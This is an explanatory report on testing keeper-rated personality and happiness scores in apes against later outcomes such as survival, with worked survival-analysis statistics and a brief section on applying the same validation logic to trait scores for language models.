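# Later outcomes as a test of trait ratings in primates and language models

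## Trait ratings, later outcomes and the statistics that link them

A trait rating is a judgement of how strongly an individual shows a described tendency, such as sociability or fearfulness, made by someone who knows that individual well. Since at least the 1970s, primatologists have studied personality in apes and monkeys by collecting such ratings from zoo keepers, laboratory staff and field assistants. Because apes live for decades, researchers can find out years after a rating which animals fell ill, had offspring or died. More recently, researchers have begun to give trait scores to language models. In principle, they can test these scores in the same way, by recording them first and then observing how the model behaves later.

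A keeper who calls an ape sociable may simply be fond of it, or may be repeating what everyone at the zoo has always said. Whether there is good evidence that the rating measures something about the ape depends largely on how the keeper made it and what researchers compare it with.

### How raters score an ape

Most of the chimpanzee studies use some version of the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire, whose full version has 54 items. Each item is an adjective followed by one to three sentences that tie it to behaviour. For example, *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* (Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the item "sociable", which describes an animal that "seeks and enjoys the company of other chimpanzees" and deals with them amicably. Raters score each item from 1 (the trait is absent or negligible) to 7 (the trait is present in extremely large amounts).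 Without the added sentence, one keeper might take "sociable" to mean friendly to visitors and another, friendly to other apes.

The adjectives come mostly from research on people. *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (Weiss, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) traces 41 of the 43 items in the first chimpanzee version to a list built around the five broad dimensions of human personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Studies of chimpanzees usually find roughly these five plus a sixth, dominance, which covers competitive prowess and fearlessness.

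At Gombe, eighteen Tanzanian field assistants, some with decades of daily observation experience, filled in a 24-item Swahili version of the questionnaire. No more than two worked at a time, at desks on opposite sides of a room, though a few took forms home. They were told not to discuss their ratings, because raters who confer don't give independent opinions. Between two and nine assistants rated each animal, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

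Items then combine into traits by simple arithmetic. For extraversion, Weiss and colleagues used

extraversion = (sociable + active − solitary − individualistic + 16) / 4

where the 16 only serves to bring the result back to the 1 to 7 range. A chimpanzee with 6 for sociable, 5 for active, 2 for solitary and 3 for individualistic gets 22/4, or 5.5. Researchers usually re-express such a trait score in standard deviations from the group's average. If the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1, this animal scores +1.

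Keepers can rate happiness in much the same way. The subjective well-being questionnaire used in *Infant rhesus macaque (Macaca mulatta) personality and subjective well-being* (Simpson, Robinson and Paukner, 2019) has four questions, each rated on a 7-point scale: how often the animal is happy, how well it achieves its goals, how satisfied it is with its social relationships, and how happy the rater would be to live as that animal for a week.

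### What researchers offer as evidence for a rating

Studies usually start by measuring **agreement between raters**. The standard measure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between animals. For the average of k raters it is (MS_B − MS_E)/MS_B, where MS_B is the variation between animals (as a mean square) and MS_E is the variation left after allowing for consistently generous or harsh raters. In the larger Gombe community, the median correlation across traits was 0.18 for a single rater. For the average of about three raters, the six traits ranged from 0.35 to 0.53, with extraversion at 0.39.

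These figures are low compared with those from zoos, and low reliability weakens the correlations observed with later outcomes. With a reliability of 0.39, a true correlation of 0.5 between extraversion and a perfectly recorded outcome would appear as about 0.31 (0.5 times the square root of 0.39). Even high agreement between raters would not show that the ratings are accurate. Field assistants who have worked together for years share stories about the animals, so their ratings are not fully independent even when they fill them in separately.

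**Stability** means that ratings stay similar over time. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* separates group-level stability, in which the population's average stays the same, from rank-order stability, in which individuals keep their places relative to one another. Forecasts about individuals need rank-order stability. Seven researchers rated 24 chimpanzees at Gombe in 1973, and Weiss and colleagues compared those scores with ratings that field assistants made of the same animals about 37 years later on a different questionnaire. Of the 48 correlations, nine were statistically significant and larger than 0.4 in absolute value, and most of those nine made sense. For example, animals rated "trustful" in 1973 tended to score high on agreeableness later. Conscientiousness did not match any of the 1973 ratings. Given that the raters, questionnaire and language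 all differed, this is decent evidence that some of the traits last, but weak evidence that conscientiousness does.

**A match with observed behaviour** is more direct evidence about the animal. The 1973 raters gave higher-ranking males higher scores for aggression and lower scores for timidity. *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* (Altschul, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018) cites further studies that tie questionnaire scores to recorded behaviour, and one that found ratings more reliable than behavioural coding. But raters form their impressions by watching the same behaviour. If a rater calls an ape sociable after watching it groom its companions for years, a correlation between the rating and the grooming record mostly shows that the rater noticed the grooming.

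**Prediction of a later outcome** is the subject of the rest of this report, and many researchers regard it as the most demanding kind of evidence. For example, in 1973 raters at Gombe scored a female chimpanzee named Passion as more aggressive, more distrustful and less gregarious than the other females. From 1975, she and her daughter killed and ate at least four infants of other females in their community. The raters could not have based their scores on the killings, which happened later. But Passion is a single animal, and people remember her ratings because of what she did afterwards. A proper test needs many animals, including aggressive ones that did not go on to kill.

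The *criterion* is the outcome against which psychologists check a score. The review *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates* documents criteria ranging from injuries and bouts of illness to lifespan. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score is related to a criterion recorded later. *Concurrent validity* is the same relation when researchers record the score and criterion at about the same time, as with the male ranks of 1973. *Extraversion predicts longer survival in gorillas*, an 18-year study by Weiss, Gartner and colleagues (2013), tested predictive validity. The 2023 Gombe study is harder to classify because Weiss and colleagues compared ratings from 2010 with ranks and paternities that mostly came before that year, so a strong relation there is informative but is not a forecast.

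### Hazards and hazard ratios

Many of the apes are still alive when the study ends, so each ape's score can't be correlated with its age at death. Counting deaths in high-scoring and low-scoring groups works better but ignores when they happened. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives an example of six smokers and six non-smokers followed for a year. One person dies in each group, so the risk of death looks identical, but the smoker dies after six months and the non-smoker after twelve. Dividing deaths by time under observation gives 1/5 = 0.20 deaths per person-year for the smokers and 1/5.5 = 0.18 for the non-smokers.

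Survival analysis builds on this idea. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the momentary risk of an event among those who have not yet had it. If T is the age at death and Δ is a short interval,

h(t) ≈ P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ

So if 100 chimpanzees reach the age of 30 and four die before 31, the hazard at 30 is about 0.04 per year. The most common way to bring in a trait score x is the Cox proportional hazards model:

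h(t|x) = h0(t)·exp(βx)

Here h0(t) is the baseline hazard, the risk of death at age t for an animal with an average score (x = 0). It can rise and fall with age in any pattern. Each extra standard deviation in the score multiplies the hazard by exp(β), which is called the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 1 means the score has no relation to the risk of death. If the ratio is 0.5, an ape one standard deviation above average has half the risk of an average ape of the same age, and an ape two standard deviations above has a quarter of the risk.

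A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that a high-scoring animal has half the average risk of death at a given age, not that it will live twice as long. In many populations the hazard rises steeply with age. If it doubles every eight years, for example, the high scorer has the same risk as an average animal eight years younger.

### Animals that outlive the study, and animals that join late

An animal's record is *right-censored* if it stops before the animal's death, because the study ended or researchers lost track of the animal. The researchers then know only that it lived at least that long. A record is *left-truncated* if it starts late. An ape first rated at 35 must have survived to 35, so the analysis counts it only from that age. Altschul and colleagues started each chimpanzee's record at the age of rating and ended the records of 17 missing animals at their last known date.

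Five invented chimpanzees show how this works. Keepers rate all of them in the same year, and researchers follow them for 18 years.

| Animal | Score x | Age when rated | Age when record ends | State at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 18 | 30 | dead |
| Bo | +1 | 26 | 42 | dead |
| Cleo | +1 | 20 | 38 | alive |
| Dan | 0 | 35 | 53 | alive |
| Eve | +1 | 33 | 51 | alive |

*Analysis of follow-up data in large biobank cohorts* (Kolde, Koitmäe and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For each death, it takes the *risk set*, the animals alive and under observation at that age, and calculates how likely it was that the animal that died would be the one to die. If r is the hazard ratio, an average animal has weight 1 in this calculation and an animal at +1 has weight r. The baseline hazard is the same for every animal in the set, so it cancels.

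Ada dies at 30. The risk set at that age is Ada, Bo and Cleo, because nobody had yet rated Dan or Eve at 30. The probability that the death falls on Ada is 1/(1 + 2r). Bo dies at 42. Cleo's record stopped at 38, so the risk set is now Bo, Dan and Eve, and the probability for Bo is r/(1 + 2r). Multiplying the two gives

L(r) = r / (1 + 2r)²

The estimate is the value of r that makes L largest, which is 0.5, so higher scorers seem to run half the risk. But L is 0.125 at r = 0.5 and 0.111 at r = 1, so the data fit "no relation" almost as well. They fit r = 0.25 exactly as well as r = 1. Two deaths provide very little information, and adding survivors barely helps, so the ape studies need either hundreds of animals or a very long follow-up.

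Suppose someone drops the three survivors because their ages at death are unknown. Only Ada and Bo remain, L becomes 1/(1 + r), and the best estimate of r falls to zero, which would mean that a high score gave perfect protection. Larger samples produce milder errors of the same kind. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 individuals with a true median survival time of 25. A standard method that accounts for censoring estimated the median at 25.1, while dropping the censored cases gave 22.1.

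Ignoring the late starts also distorts the estimate. If Dan and Eve count as at risk from birth, they join the risk set at 30 and the estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.58. They do not belong in that set, because if Dan had died at 30, no keeper would have rated him at 35 and he would not be in the table. Alligon and colleagues cite a well-known case of this mistake, a study which found that actors who won Academy Awards lived almost four years longer than less successful performers. Winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that allowed for this found no significant difference.

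The model treats every hazard ratio as constant over the whole follow-up. Kolde and colleagues think this is rarely true, so they advise reading the figure as a weighted average over the period. Even when a hazard ratio is far from 1, the score can be a poor guide to individuals. Bo, for example, scored higher than Dan but died younger. Causal readings are more contentious. According to *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, some researchers dispute them even for randomised trials, and sociability in apes is not randomly assigned.

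### Trait scores for language models

A trait score for a language model is also a number for one tendency, but it can come from three quite different places.

Trait scores for a language model can come from three sources. The one that takes the least work is self-report, in which a researcher gives the model a questionnaire, often one written for people, and asks it to answer each item on a numbered scale. The scores are then calculated as they are for the apes, except that the model rates itself. The second source is a rating by a person or, more often, another language model, which reads a set of the model's conversations and scores them for traits such as agreeableness. This is the closest to a keeper's judgement, though the rater usually knows the model only from a batch of transcripts, while a keeper has known the ape for years. The third source is behaviour in set scenarios. For example,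 a researcher might write 200 conversations in which a user insists on something false, and use the share in which the model gives in as the score.

Trait scores for language models can have the same kinds of evidence behind them as scores for apes. Two raters can agree about a model, its questionnaire answers can stay stable from one week to the next, and its score can match its behaviour in a test that same afternoon. Predictive validity again requires a score fixed beforehand and a criterion recorded afterwards. Because models have no natural lifespan, the criterion will usually be a rate or count of some behaviour, and an ordinary correlation can often replace the hazard ratio.

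## Why predicting a later outcome is a hard test, and what it leaves unproved

A trait questionnaire can pass the usual checks even if it contains no information about how the animals behave. If every keeper at a zoo believes that large male chimpanzees are bullies, the keepers will rate those males high on "bullying" and "aggressive" and low on "gentle". Their ratings will agree because they share the belief, and the three items will correlate because the words are close or opposite in meaning. If the belief lasts for ten years, the ratings will also stay stable over that time.

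Now suppose the high scorers die younger than the rest. The keepers' shared belief doesn't easily explain that, because the dates of death come from the zoo's records, not from the keepers, and the animals were still alive when the keepers rated them. The forecast could also have failed, since the high scorers might have lived as long as the others.

In their 2023 study of Gombe males, Weiss and colleagues found that trait scores were related to rank and to siring offspring, and they take this to demonstrate that "ratings are a valid way to measure animal personality". Altschul and colleagues use different evidence to answer the suspicion that keepers project human characteristics onto apes. Coded observations of behaviour produce much the same traits as ratings do, and the ratings are heritable, meaning that part of the variation in them follows genetic relatedness. A keeper's fondness for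 particular apes shouldn't produce that pattern, though a keeper who knows a mother may well expect her daughter to be like her.

Ratings might predict death even if they reflect a stereotype. If large males die younger because of their size, keepers' beliefs about them would predict death only because those beliefs follow body size. Beliefs can also affect how keepers treat an animal. Captive chimpanzees depend on people for their health care. A keeper who thinks a male is a bully may keep away from him and notice an illness a week late, so a stereotype could contribute to his death. Researchers can reduce both problems by adjusting for body size and by using raters who don't look after the animals.

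### Cronbach and Meehl's narrower claim

Psychologists worked out this argument for people decades before anyone applied it to apes. The classic statement, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), gives outcome prediction a limited role.

Sometimes a tester cares about the criterion itself, meaning the outcome the test is used to predict. An employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a vet deciding which gorillas to examine more often can use a score that predicts illness, whatever the score is called.

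Claiming that a score measures sociability is different from claiming that it predicts a later outcome. Cronbach and Meehl call the evidence for the first kind of claim construct validation. A construct is an attribute that people are assumed to have and to show in their test performance. In their example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation. But the correlation doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat at the news.

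In further invented results, Test X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because a test of ambition should correlate with class and career aims.

For this reason, Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions of very different things than to a series of similar ones. One of their examples is a scale from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire used in psychiatry. The scale's developers derived it from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, pupils who went on to drop out of high school, and professional actors. It is hard to think of a single alternative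 explanation that covers all these groups.

Death is a better test of a sociability rating than the grooming record in the previous section, because the item "sociable" doesn't refer to lifespan.

Cronbach and Meehl also question the assumption that the criterion is more trustworthy than the test. They describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that correlates poorly with this psychiatrist's ratings may be no worse than the ratings. Deaths have the advantage that recording them requires no such judgement, but even a perfectly recorded death can be a poor indicator of a trait, because apes die for many reasons unrelated to temperament.

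### Scores that predict without measuring

A score can predict a later outcome without measuring the trait it is meant to measure. A count of grey hairs would probably predict death in chimpanzees better than any personality questionnaire, but it wouldn't measure extraversion. The same problem can be harder to notice in a questionnaire score. Suppose a keeper rates an ape as inactive and solitary, and two years later the ape dies of a heart condition that was already making it listless. The keeper described the ape accurately and the score predicted the death, but the score reflected disease. This possibility also arose for the orang-utans discussed in the next section.

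*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity in a way that rules such cases out. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test results. An extraversion questionnaire is therefore valid if apes really differ in extraversion and these differences lead keepers to circle different numbers. A correlation with lifespan, however high, isn't part of the definition. If heart disease produced the low scores in the example, the questionnaire was measuring heart disease in that ape.

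Some people in testing use "validity" differently. Petersen (2024) quotes the official American standards for educational and psychological tests, which define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Under that definition, the same ratings can be valid for choosing which apes to examine but invalid as measures of extraversion.

Borsboom and colleagues also conclude that researchers should stop looking at how the attribute relates to other attributes and study how it affects the test scores. For apes, that would mean finding out what a keeper sees, remembers and counts when choosing a rating of 5 over a 3. Researchers could, for example, show raters footage of unfamiliar apes and vary how much social contact it contains.

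Their definition is persuasive, since someone who says that a questionnaire measures extraversion seems to be saying that extraversion affects the answers. Their advice about research is less convincing. Keepers' ratings might reflect a real trait, but they might instead reflect gossip, body size or hidden illness, and these explanations have different implications for what happens later. If the ratings reflected only gossip, they would be unrelated to lifespan, apart from any effect on care. Hidden illness should mostly cause deaths soon after the rating, while a lasting trait should still be related to deaths ten or fifteen years later. A long follow-up can therefore rule out some of these explanations, even though the remaining correlation is not itself what makes the questionnaire valid.

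An experiment would be an even better test where researchers can change the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl describe patients who did worse on a maze test after brain surgery but about as well as before on ordinary verbal tests. This was an argument that the maze test measured planning better. Researchers won't operate on apes to check a questionnaire, but they can retrain a language model to be more agreeable and see whether its agreeableness score rises.

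Successfully predicting a later outcome is probably the best available evidence against the suspicion that keepers are repeating one another's opinions. It is much weaker evidence of what the keepers have detected, and one successful prediction doesn't show that the trait has the right name.

### Traits that fail to predict

Even an accurate rating of a real trait will fail to predict an outcome that the trait doesn't influence. Altschul and colleagues allowed for this when they tested whether conscientiousness was related to lifespan in captive chimpanzees. Conscientious people tend to live longer, and one explanation is that they exercise more and look after themselves better, which captive chimpanzees have little opportunity to do. The researchers expected conscientious chimpanzees to live longer too, but wrote that if they didn't, the link in humans might be due to health habits.

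They found no link. Their explanation is reasonable and doesn't count against the questionnaire. But they would also have found no link if the questionnaire didn't measure conscientiousness at all. In the previous section's Gombe comparison, conscientiousness was also the trait that matched none of the 1973 ratings.

Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the trait, the theory linking the trait to the outcome may be wrong, or the study may have tested the prediction badly. Researchers can blame the theory, but a revised theory needs new data. They warn that a test developer who keeps the test and blames the theory every time is heading for "delusion" unless the research continues with a better theory.

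Weiss and colleagues cite studies in which chimpanzees with higher conscientiousness scores did better on cognitive tasks. Self-control could plausibly affect performance on such tasks, so this is a more suitable criterion than lifespan in a zoo. The results are some evidence for the trait, but they would be stronger if the researchers had named the tasks and the direction of the relation beforehand, because a test isn't hard when researchers can explain either result equally well.

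### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

Predictions can also fail because the measurements are noisy. The earlier calculation for extraversion at Gombe allowed for error in the ratings only, but outcomes contain error too. Suppose each score is the animal's true level plus random error. The error spreads the scores out, but it doesn't rise or fall with the outcome. The covariance between score and outcome therefore stays the same, while the standard deviation of the scores grows. Error in the outcome has the same effect on the other side. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations,

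observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

Measurement error in a trait score or a later outcome shrinks the observed correlation between them, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the score and 0.5 for the outcome, the observed correlation is 0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.18.

Weaker correlations are much harder to detect in a small population. Researchers need about 85 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 240 to have the same chance with a correlation of 0.18. A study with 85 animals would miss the weaker correlation roughly six times in ten, so a null result from it is only slight evidence against the trait.

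A one-year count of illnesses is an unreliable outcome because it depends heavily on luck, much of which averages out over ten years. Zoos usually know when an ape died, so dates of death have almost no recording error. But two apes with the same constitution and temperament may still die twenty years apart because one of them caught an infection. This luck weakens the correlation with trait ratings just as recording error does, and nobody can measure it by repeating the observation, since each ape dies only once.

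Researchers can reverse the formula and divide 0.18 by √0.35 to recover a true correlation of about 0.30. This also multiplies the margin of error by 1.7, so it can't make an uncertain result more certain.

At the zoo with the shared stereotype, there is a further problem: researchers usually estimate reliability from agreement between raters, so a belief shared by all the keepers counts as true variation. If half of the 0.7 comes from a belief that has nothing to do with the animal or its lifespan, the useful part of the reliability is only 0.35, and the observed correlation falls to about 0.13. High agreement can therefore make researchers too optimistic about finding a relation. High consistency between items can also mislead, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that it may even lower validity. Ratings on five near-synonyms of "friendly" will agree better than ratings on five varied items, but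 they will cover less of what makes an ape sociable.

### How large the relation is in people

Human studies include far more deaths than ape studies, so they give a sense of what to expect from the apes. In 2007, Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues reviewed long-term prospective studies and compared personality traits with socioeconomic status and cognitive ability as predictors of mortality, divorce and occupational success. They couldn't distinguish the size of the personality effects from that of the other two. This was a strong reply to the common view that personality effects are too small to matter. However, their trait categories were broad. According to a later review, the measures they counted as neuroticism included pessimism and "sense of coherence". Scores can therefore predict death while it remains unclear which trait is responsible.

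In *Personality predicts mortality risk*, Graham, Rutsohn and colleagues (2017) took more care to make comparisons consistent, running a coordinated analysis of 15 international datasets with 44,094 participants. People higher in neuroticism, or lower in conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness, were more likely to die during the follow-up. Smoking accounted for a small part of the link between neuroticism and mortality. *Vital personality scores and healthy aging* builds on a mortality meta-analysis with hazard ratios ranging from 0.87 for conscientiousness to 1.08 for neuroticism.

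*Personality and Mortality Risk* (McGeehan, Sutin and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent synthesis, combined 28 studies of 569,859 people, of whom 43,851 died. Higher neuroticism was associated with a higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.04), and higher extraversion with a lower risk (0.97, 0.94 to 0.99). More conscientious people also had a lower risk. Agreeableness had no detectable association with risk, and the apparent benefit of openness was no longer detectable after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

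These effects are small. If the hazard doubles every eight years, as in the previous section's example, a hazard ratio of 0.87 is equivalent to being about 1.6 years younger, and 1.03 to being about four months older. The neuroticism figure, 1.03, is slightly too low because some studies measured neuroticism in questionnaire points instead of standard deviations. McGeehan and colleagues got 1.04 when they used only the studies with standardised scores.

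The results also vary by region. Extraversion was protective in North America and Australia but not elsewhere. McGeehan and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between 0.89 and 1.06, so another population might show no benefit or even a slight harm. Conscientiousness has the most consistent record, but the syntheses disagree about agreeableness. Willroth, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of Personality Trait Level and Change With Mortality Risk*, still include it among the traits of people who tend to live longer.

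Most people in these studies rated themselves, and they may have known they were unwell. Large cohorts let researchers check how much this matters. *Personality and cardiovascular mortality risk* followed 43,027 people in five cohorts for an average of about 12 years. Each extra standard deviation of conscientiousness was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.82 for death from coronary heart disease, and adjusting for health behaviours weakened the relation only slightly. The relation was also similar in people with and without cardiovascular disease at the start. If existing heart disease had been lowering conscientiousness scores, the relation should have been weaker among those who began healthy. Undiagnosed disease could still explain part of it.

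The evidence for neuroticism is less clear. McGeehan and colleagues found a weaker link between neuroticism and death in studies that adjusted for health behaviours, biological markers or existing disease. Poor health may have raised both neuroticism scores and the risk of death. Or neurotic people may smoke more and die of it, in which case adjusting for smoking removes part of a real effect.

Effects of this size would be hard to find in apes. For an 80% chance of detecting a relation, a study using a Cox model needs about 7.85 / (ln HR)² deaths, where HR is the hazard ratio per standard deviation. A hazard ratio of 0.87 requires about 400 deaths and one of 1.03 about 9,000, but one of 0.5 requires only 16. A small ape study can therefore reliably detect only relations much stronger than those in people. Such strong relations may exist, since apes differ from people and live in different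 conditions. But small studies with significant results tend to overestimate the effect, so if one reports a hazard ratio far from 1, the ratio will probably be closer to 1 when someone repeats the study with more animals.

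## Orang-utans and gorillas: rated happiness, rated extraversion and survival

*Happy orang-utans live longer lives* (Weiss, Adams and King, 2011) followed 184 zoo orang-utans for about seven years and found that those whose keepers had rated them happier tended to live longer. The relation between ratings and survival was much stronger than in the human studies. An orang-utan one standard deviation above average in happiness had about the same risk of death as one 11 years younger but one standard deviation below average.

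Only 25 of the orang-utans died after a keeper rated them, so the figure of 11 years is very uncertain and probably too high. Some of the unhappy animals may also have already been ill when they were rated. The 2013 gorilla study by Weiss and other colleagues had more deaths and a much longer follow-up, so it is better evidence on both points, though it tested extraversion instead of happiness.

### What the keepers rated

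Keepers answered at least one happiness question about 172 of the animals: 89 Sumatran orang-utans, 53 Bornean and 30 hybrids. The questionnaire goes back to King and Landau, who adapted it from a human scale, according to Lawrence, Vigors and Sandøe (2019), in *What Is so Positive about Positive Animal Welfare?*

The four questions cover the animal's mood, its social life, its success in achieving goals and how happy the keeper would be in its place. Weiss explained in Live Science's *Happiness a Key to Long Life for Humans and Orangutans* that the last question was meant to capture the animal's well-being more generally. A sick orang-utan could easily score low on all four.

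Weiss told Live Science that such impressions are "valid indicators of an animal's welfare" and that people should not dismiss them as wishful thinking. The survival result supports this if welfare includes physical health, but it's much weaker evidence about how the orang-utan feels. A date of death isn't a gold standard for checking an animal's emotional state, and Lawrence and colleagues point out that researchers don't have one.

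### What 11 years of age means

The researchers adjusted for age, sex, species and the number of times each animal had moved between zoos. Age matters most, because older animals die sooner and great apes' scores on this questionnaire tend to fall from youth until about their early thirties. Without the adjustment, some of the apparent benefit of happiness would be due to youth. Sex matters too, because male orang-utans die younger than females.

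In a hazard model with these predictors, the log of an animal's risk is a sum:

ln(hazard) = baseline + β(age) × age + β(happiness) × happiness + terms for sex, species and transfers

Moving from one standard deviation below average happiness to one above changes the log risk by 2 × β(happiness). Eleven years of ageing changes it by 11 × β(age). Weiss and colleagues found these two changes to be about equal in size, so, ignoring the sign,

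2 × β(happiness) = 11 × β(age)

One standard deviation of happiness is therefore equivalent to about 5.5 years of age. To turn this into a hazard ratio, we need to know how quickly risk rises with age. The abstract gives the result only in years, so the table below uses three assumed rates.

| Assumed rise in risk per year of age | Risk of an unhappy animal (−1) relative to a happy one (+1) | Risk ratio for one standard deviation less happiness |
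|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| 8% | 2.33 | 1.53 |
| 12% | 3.48 | 1.87 |

The middle row comes from raising 1.08 to the 11th power, which gives 2.33, and taking the square root, which gives 1.53. The inverse, about 0.65, would be the hazard ratio for each extra standard deviation of happiness. The strongest all-cause figure quoted earlier for people was 0.87, for conscientiousness. The rest of this section uses the 8% assumption.

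These 11 years are a difference in risk of death, and the difference in lifespan is smaller. Discover's *To Live Longer, Be a Happy Ape* wrongly describes them as "11 years of living". About one in six of the orang-utans died in seven years, or roughly 2.6% a year. For example, an unhappy orang-utan might have a 4% yearly risk of death and a happy one of the same age 1.7%, with both risks rising 8% a year. Half of the animals like the first would be dead in about 11 years, and half of those like the second in about 18, so happiness would go with about seven extra years of life.

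### How little 25 deaths can show

Thirty-one of the orang-utans died, and 25 of them died an average of 3.4 years after a keeper had rated them. As with the five invented chimpanzees, nearly all the information about survival comes from the deaths.

If the score is in standard deviations, each death adds roughly one unit of information, so the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about 1/√D, where D is the number of deaths. With 25 deaths, the standard error is about 0.2. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is a log hazard ratio of 0.39, or a hazard ratio of 1.48.

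A study whose true ratio is exactly 1.48 will reach significance only half the time, since its estimate is as likely to land below the true value as above it. For an 80% chance, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out. Setting the log ratio equal to (1.96 + 0.84)/√D and rearranging gives the formula used in the previous section:

deaths needed ≈ 7.85 / (ln HR)²

With 25 deaths, the study could reliably detect only ratios of about 1.75 or more, or about 0.57 or less, per standard deviation. Reliably detecting a true ratio of 1.53 would require about 44 deaths.

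To reach significance, the study also had to estimate a gap of at least about ten years of age between happy and unhappy animals, which is what a ratio of 1.48 corresponds to at an 8% rise per year. It reported 11 years, barely above that minimum. If the true gap were four or six years, the study could have reached significance only by overestimating it considerably.

If the true ratio were 1.25, or a gap of about six years, and many teams each ran a study with 25 deaths, their estimates would scatter around 1.25 by chance. About one team in five would get a significant result, and the average ratio among those teams would be about 1.65, or 13 years. The other teams would report no significant effect, or perhaps not publish. Anyone who read only the significant studies would think happiness matters about twice as much as it does.

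The estimate is also very uncertain. A ratio of 1.53 with a standard error of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 2.26, which is equivalent to an age difference of anywhere from less than one year to about 21 years. Even this range assumes that the effect of age is known exactly, but the researchers had to estimate it from the same few deaths. I think the study is moderate evidence that keepers' happiness ratings are related to survival, but almost no evidence of how strongly.

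### Were the unhappy orang-utans already ill?

In the previous section's example, a heart condition had already made an ape listless. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect, or an early stage of it, produces the supposed cause.

According to Live Science, the researchers thought happiness itself was unlikely to lengthen an orang-utan's life. Weiss suggested that low happiness might be an early sign of health problems that ordinary screening misses.

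The average of 3.4 years between rating and death doesn't show whether illness explains the link between happiness and survival. Deaths spread evenly over seven years would give an average of about 3.5 years, so there is no sign of a cluster of deaths soon after the ratings. But the illness explanation depends on which animals died early. If the unhappy ones died mostly in the first two years and the happy ones later, the overall average could be the same.

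A common check is to remove every animal that died within, say, two years of its rating, measure survival for the rest from the two-year mark, and estimate the hazard ratio again. If the low ratings mostly reflected serious illness, the ratio should move towards 1, because most of the sick animals are no longer in the sample. If the ratio hardly changes, illness at the time of rating is a less likely explanation, though a slow disease could still be responsible.

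The abstract mentions no such check, and Weiss was still offering undetected illness as an explanation after publication. The check would have had little chance of settling the question. If deaths were spread evenly, dropping the first two years would leave about 18 deaths, and a ratio would then have to reach 1.59 to be significant, so a real ratio of 1.53 would not be.

Weiss also suggested that unhappy orang-utans live in stressful physical or social surroundings, which also damage their health. Excluding early deaths doesn't rule this out, since an enclosure can stay bad for decades. *Factors influencing the well-being and longevity of captive female orangutans* (Cocks, 2007) provides some independent support, identifying aspects of husbandry that appeared critical to females' long-term survival. Comparing orang-utans only with others at the same zoo would remove differences between zoos,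 but there would then be few animals to compare with many of the 25 that died.

Another possibility is that the same genes contribute to both a cheerful manner and good health. Well-being ratings are heritable in several primates and share some of their genetic basis with personality.

If low ratings are an early sign of illness, vets should examine unhappy orang-utans more often, and the questionnaire is useful as a cheap warning. If the surroundings are the cause, zoos should improve them. Weiss said he hoped eventually to test whether interventions can improve happiness. Following the animals' health afterwards would help to distinguish between the two explanations, if the intervention didn't also include better medical care.

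### Extraversion and survival in gorillas

In *Personality and subjective well-being in orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus and Pongo abelii)*, raters scored 152 orang-utans on 48 personality descriptors and also scored 140 of them on well-being. Animals rated as happier tended to be rated as more extraverted, more agreeable and less neurotic. Some of the apparent benefit of happiness could therefore be a benefit of extraversion, or the other way round.

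The gorilla study tested whether rated personality was related to survival. Raters scored 298 western lowland gorillas in 1993, and Weiss and colleagues analysed the survival of 283 of them, in 42 zoos, over the next 18 years. The University of Edinburgh's *Extraverted gorillas* describes the raters as keepers, volunteers, researchers and caretakers who knew the animals well. Of the four traits they scored, only extraversion, which covered sociability, activity, play and curiosity, was detectably related to survival. More extraverted gorillas lived longer, even after the analysis adjusted for age, sex, rearing and moves between zoos.

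The age adjustment matters a lot here. Captive gorillas show strong age-related declines, as Altschul and colleagues note, and young gorillas have more years ahead of them whatever their temperament. If the model adjusted poorly for age, some of the effect of age could appear as an effect of extraversion.

Weiss and colleagues used Weibull accelerated failure time models, which describe a trait's effect on survival time directly. A one-unit rise in the score multiplies the time to death by some factor, the time ratio. In a Weibull model, the hazard changes as a power of time, and the two kinds of ratio are connected by

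hazard ratio = 1 / (time ratio)^k

where k describes how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and a time ratio of 1.3 equals a hazard ratio of 0.77. If k is 2, the hazard rises in proportion to time, and the same time ratio equals a hazard ratio of 0.59.

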